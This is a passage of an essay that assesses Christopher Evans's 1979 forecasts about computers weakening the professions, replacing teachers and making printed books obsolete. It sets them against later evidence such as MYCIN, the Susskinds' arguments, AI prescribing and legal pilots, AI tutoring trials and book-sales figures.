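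One explanation for the modest effect so far is that organisations change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however fast an AI discovers it, and firms, regulators and professions have their own reasons to move slowly. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask which of these obstacles could safely be removed, for example whether computer simulation could replace part of drug testing.

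Evans's predictions are a good example of the view that Kapoor and colleagues reject, which they call technological determinism. He assumed that social change would keep up with the chip, and it did not. But his record is only one case, and modern AI, unlike a 1979 microprocessor, may help firms adopt it. A firm that bought a microprocessor had to find a programmer, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff before it gained much. An AI system that can write the program and help redesign the procedures may shorten that delay, and a new company can build itself around AI without having to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues reply in part that AI is improving much faster on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Reorganising a business is a very open-ended task, so their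 prediction depends heavily on how long AI continues to lag on such tasks.

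## Doctors, lawyers, teachers and the printed book

Evans expected computers to weaken the professions, meaning occupations such as medicine and law whose members hold specialist knowledge and control who may practise. The blog post *The Mighty Micro* lists "a decline in the influence of the professions" among his predictions. That wording suggests a loss of power more than a fall in numbers, and neither the blogger nor the reviewers mention a forecast of how many doctors or lawyers there would be in 2000.

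### The medical computer

People who summarised the book reported Evans's conclusion about the professions but not his reasons. He probably reasoned that professionals get much of their power from knowing things their clients don't, so clients who could look those things up on a cheap machine would have less need to defer to them.

The pocket-size diagnostic aid advertised on the book's American paperback would have made doctors better informed and left patients as dependent on them as before. The medical computer described in Hillary's account of the book would instead have competed with doctors directly, because patients would have consulted it for diagnosis and treatment.

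None of these writers reports a specific forecast for lawyers. The test in Reason is whether a task is exactly defined and needs no judgment. By that test, a computer of 1979 might have filled in a standard will or lease but could not have told a client whether to settle a case.

Hillary wondered whether people would accept that a medical computer was at least as reliable as a "real" doctor. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics, had already met that standard on one narrow problem. In a test that Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists judged recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from the program. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations and no more than 62.5 per cent of those from any member of the Stanford faculty. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Doctors would have had to spend a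 long time typing in each patient's details, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

### What a licence adds to knowledge

In Britain, a patient who knows which antibiotic she needs generally still can't buy it without a prescription. The doctor's power to prescribe comes from a licence, which the patient can't get by reading. If the drug harms her, she can complain to the doctor's regulator or sue for negligence. She may also want somebody who knows her to take responsibility for the decision, particularly if the illness is serious.

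Lawyers in England have less of this protection. The law reserves some work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, but almost anyone may sell legal advice. Cheap knowledge should therefore have hurt lawyers more than doctors. Yet England and Wales now have roughly four times as many practising solicitors as in 1979, while the number of doctors per head in Britain has more than doubled. People still pay for advice they could in principle look up, perhaps because there is much more law than there was and they want someone to apply it to their own case.

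These numbers show that neither profession has collapsed, but Evans has a better case for his forecast that they would lose influence. Gardner (2016), in *Is There a Future for the Professions?*, describes clients who arrive as well informed as the professional, and sometimes better, thanks to search engines and contact with other people in their position. Clients and professionals increasingly treat each other as equals. This is close to what Evans predicted, though it came mostly from the internet, which, as the blogger points out, Evans did not foresee.

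Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, thinks markets have also shaken the professions. Since about 1980, large organisations have hired professionals to serve the organisation's goals. General Electric, for example, employed more than a thousand lawyers. A lawyer on a company's payroll has less independence than one with her own small practice, regardless of the computers they use, so it is hard to say how much of the professions' lost influence Evans's argument explains.

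### The Susskinds and their critics

Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, made a much fuller case against the professions in a 2015 book. In their summary of it, *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) say that professions exist because nobody can know everything, and that society therefore struck a "grand bargain" with certain groups. It gave them the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and in return they looked after the knowledge behind those services. The Susskinds think this bargain now serves the public badly, because most people can't afford a first-rate doctor or lawyer and many can't afford one at all.

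In the Susskinds' account, employers divide professional work into tasks, and many of these turn out to be routine enough for a machine or a less qualified person. A nurse with a good diagnostic system, for instance, might do work that once needed a doctor. The Susskinds don't expect a robot to take over a lawyer's whole job at once. In the medium term, they expect professionals to move into new roles, without mass unemployment. In the long run, they foresee "a steady decline in the need for human professionals", as quoted in infolaw's *The Future of the Professions*. This goes further than the loss of influence that Evans predicted, according to accounts of his work.

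The Susskinds also offer an answer to the problem of judgment, which Evans did not resolve with his argument from cheap chips. In 1988 Richard Susskind helped build a program that advised on a British statute about latent damage. Its makers asked the leading expert on the statute how he solved such problems and turned his explanation into rules. The makers assumed that a computer could never beat the world chess champion, because a great player can't explain his intuition. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining up to 330 million moves a second, without using any account of how Kasparov thought. The Susskinds use the term "AI fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a machine must copy an expert's thinking to match the expert's results.

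They apply the same idea to professional judgment. Clients ask for judgment because they are uncertain, so the question is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person. Stanford researchers trained a system on 129,450 images to tell from a photograph whether a skin lesion was cancerous, and it was as accurate as leading dermatologists.

This argument is strong when someone can check the right answer, as when a laboratory examines the lesion and finds out who was right. It is weaker when the client is unsure what to aim for. A very ill patient may have to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and would still have to choose even with a perfect forecast of both.

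*Automating the Professions*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, mainly argues that the Susskinds mistake the delivery of expertise for the whole of a professional's role. Lawyers must balance loyalty to a client against their duty to the court, and teachers must decide whether to deal with a disruptive child or send him out so that the others can learn. Professionals have some freedom to govern themselves because they face such conflicts, and society insists that a human being be directly responsible for the result. The Susskinds accept that there may be tasks machines ought not to perform, such as deciding to turn off life support, and call for public debate about them. The reviewer thinks such dilemmas are far more common in medicine than the Susskinds allow.

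Some of the review's other evidence is now out of date. It cites an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that lawyers faced a less than 4 per cent risk of automation, which predates AI systems that can draft a contract on request. The reviewer also doubted that diagnostic machines were near, because American regulators had just acted against firms selling unproven skin-cancer apps, but the Stanford result appeared in 2017. The economist James Bessen provides more useful evidence in his finding that the number of paralegals grew robustly even as software, from the late 1990s, took over much of their work of searching documents for lawsuits.

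Liability is a more practical problem. A reviewer for the LSE was surprised that the book sets the subject aside, given Richard Susskind's legal background. But liability need not protect professionals for ever. Drug manufacturers are already liable for faulty products, and a legislature could make the supplier of a medical AI liable for its mistakes and require the supplier to carry insurance.

The Australian legal scholar Michael Guihot (2019) argues in *New Technology, the Death of the BigLaw Monopoly* that lawyers brought the disruption on themselves. Their control over who may practise gave them a monopoly, which let large firms overcharge and put off innovation until clients rebelled. Technology was only the tool that clients and new competitors used. Guihot also thinks that computers could become better professionals than humans, because they have no financial interest of their own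 and their makers can program them to put the client first. But the companies that own the computers usually want to make a profit. The Susskinds see this danger more clearly, and warn that technology companies could become the new gatekeepers of knowledge.

### AI in medicine and law in 2026

In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The company says this is a first for the United States. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

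The pilot reduces the doctor's role in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so a mistake is unlikely to do great harm.

This is the nearest thing yet to the medical computer in Hillary's review, and it came about 25 years behind Evans's timetable. It required the state's permission as well as better software. The physician keeps the final responsibility at first and gives up a little more of the routine work at each stage. If regulators extend the same method to other conditions, doctors could lose much of their ordinary prescribing without any single decision to replace them. However, acne is an easy place to start, and patients who let a computer choose their skin cream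 may not accept its advice on chemotherapy.

English regulators have taken a similar approach to law. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the courts. The system is not allowed to propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work. That June, the High Court warned lawyers that citing fictitious AI-generated cases in court could lead to contempt proceedings.

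### Computers in the classroom

Evans thought computer-based education would have begun to supplant schools and teachers by 2000. Its attraction is that a program can respond to every answer a pupil gives, while a teacher with thirty pupils has to choose a pace that will bore some of them and lose others. Once somebody has written a good program, teaching each extra pupil costs very little.

But someone had to write good teaching software, and hardly anyone had. A contributor to Creative Computing (1984), a magazine for computer enthusiasts, wrote that almost all the learning software on sale to schools in the United States was poor and much of it was trivia. The contributor also thought that brief workshops left teachers unprepared, and that some of the training in schools of education was worse than none.

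The way schools spent money made this worse. Education Week (1982) interviewed a researcher named Tucker, who had $220,000 from the Carnegie Corporation to assess the new technologies. He doubted that schools would look very different in five or even ten years. Responsibility for buying was scattered among many people, so a company that invested in good software could not count on selling it. Tucker also blamed the weak economy and a political climate unfavourable to education spending, and the price of chips had no effect on most of these problems.

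Computers entered British classrooms mainly as something to learn about. The government's school computer scheme and the BBC Computer Literacy Project taught children to use and program the machines, and a school with one or two of them could hardly have replaced its teachers with them. Later the internet made computers a normal tool for other subjects. Phillips writes in *Does the Book Have a Future?* that by about 2015 teachers were encouraging pupils to search online for homework instead of using an encyclopaedia. The blogger who revisited Evans's predictions concludes that computers now pervade education, but with teachers as guides rather than in the "didactic and solitary way" Evans had imagined.

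Online university courses have attracted many students, but most people who start one never finish it. The Susskinds report that more people signed up for Harvard's online courses in a single year than had ever attended the university. The courses seemed for a while to prove Evans right, but signing up takes little effort, and a teacher who notices that a student has stopped working can do something about it.

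AI tutors are much better teachers than the programs of the 1980s. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 Harvard physics students. In one week, half the students had a lesson in class, with group work and help from instructors, while the others studied the same material at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the following week. Tests before and after each lesson showed that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and they typically took less time.

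The comparison was demanding because the classroom lessons already used methods that work better than ordinary lectures. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards. Harvard students are also unusually good at working alone, and their instructors had designed the tutor's lessons and supplied it with worked solutions. The trial is good evidence that AI can teach a well-prepared lesson to a willing adult. It is much harder to say whether AI could get a reluctant twelve-year-old through a school year.

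Schools also look after children while their parents work. Evans's forecasts were consistent on this point, because parents who worked twenty hours a week from home could have supervised a child at a teaching computer. Without that short week, most families still need somewhere to send their children, however good the software is.

### The printed book

Cheap storage that could fit a whole library in the space of one book gave Evans good reason to expect print to be virtually obsolete by 2000. Each printed copy costs money for paper, printing and shelf space, while an electronic copy costs almost nothing once the reader owns the machine.

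Evans was right about storage, and even somewhat cautious. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 600,000 bytes as plain text. A CD-ROM, on sale from the mid-1980s, held about 650 million bytes, so a disc much thinner than a printed novel could store the text of roughly a thousand such novels.

Calhoun objected in 1981 that people who predicted the end of print had overlooked the difficulty of reading from a screen. Computers still relied on cathode-ray tubes, the bulky glass tubes used in television sets, which were unpleasant to read for long and could strain the eyes. They also used a lot of power, so people were unlikely to read from them in bed. Calhoun correctly expected practical liquid crystal screens by the end of the century.

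In *1984*, Martyn Goff (1984), the director of Britain's National Book League, understood Evans to have forecast the beginning of the end of the book within ten years. By January 1984 half that time had passed, "yet more books than ever are being sold and borrowed". Goff's job was to promote books, but he did not dismiss the threat. He worried that companies which had spent millions on the new technology would sell it to children relentlessly. But he also pointed out that books were cheap, private and portable, and that a reader could flick back through one faster than through any tape.

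Those advantages matter much more for reference books than for novels. A computer can find a spelling faster than someone turning pages, but search is little help to a person reading a novel from start to finish. A 2007 article in Prospect reported that British sales of dictionaries and guides to English usage had fallen by 40 per cent in four years, while book sales as a whole were still rising. Sales of atlases and encyclopaedias were falling too, and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave up its printed edition in 2012. Evans's prediction for reference works was about a decade early, which is within the margin he allowed himself.

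Novels are a better test of Calhoun's objection. In 1994 the novelist E. Annie Proulx said that nobody would ever read a novel on a "twitchy little screen". Sony's reader of 2006 and Amazon's Kindle of 2007 had screens that looked much more like paper, and the Kindle created a mass market for ebooks, particularly genre fiction. If only poor screens had protected print, printed novels should then have declined as printed dictionaries did. But Phillips cites an American survey from January 2014 in which 28 per cent of adults had read an ebook and about seven in ten had read a printed book. Shops and websites in the UK still sold nearly 200 million printed books in 2024.

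Borrowing has held up much less well since Goff wrote. Loans from British public libraries fell by 27 per cent between 2003–04 and 2013–14, and the number of active borrowers fell by about a third, from 14.8 million to 9.8 million. Libraries also had fewer books to lend by the end of that decade, so a loss of interest in reading does not fully explain the decline.

Other uses of screens may threaten the printed novel more than the electronic book does. British adults spent just under ten hours a week online in 2005 and more than twenty by 2014. Asked in a survey which media device they would miss most, only 5 per cent chose a book. Phillips quotes an Amazon executive who thought that the real competition was for people's time, from films, games and the web. Evans expected readers to move from paper to screens, but many who did so now use their screens for something other than books.
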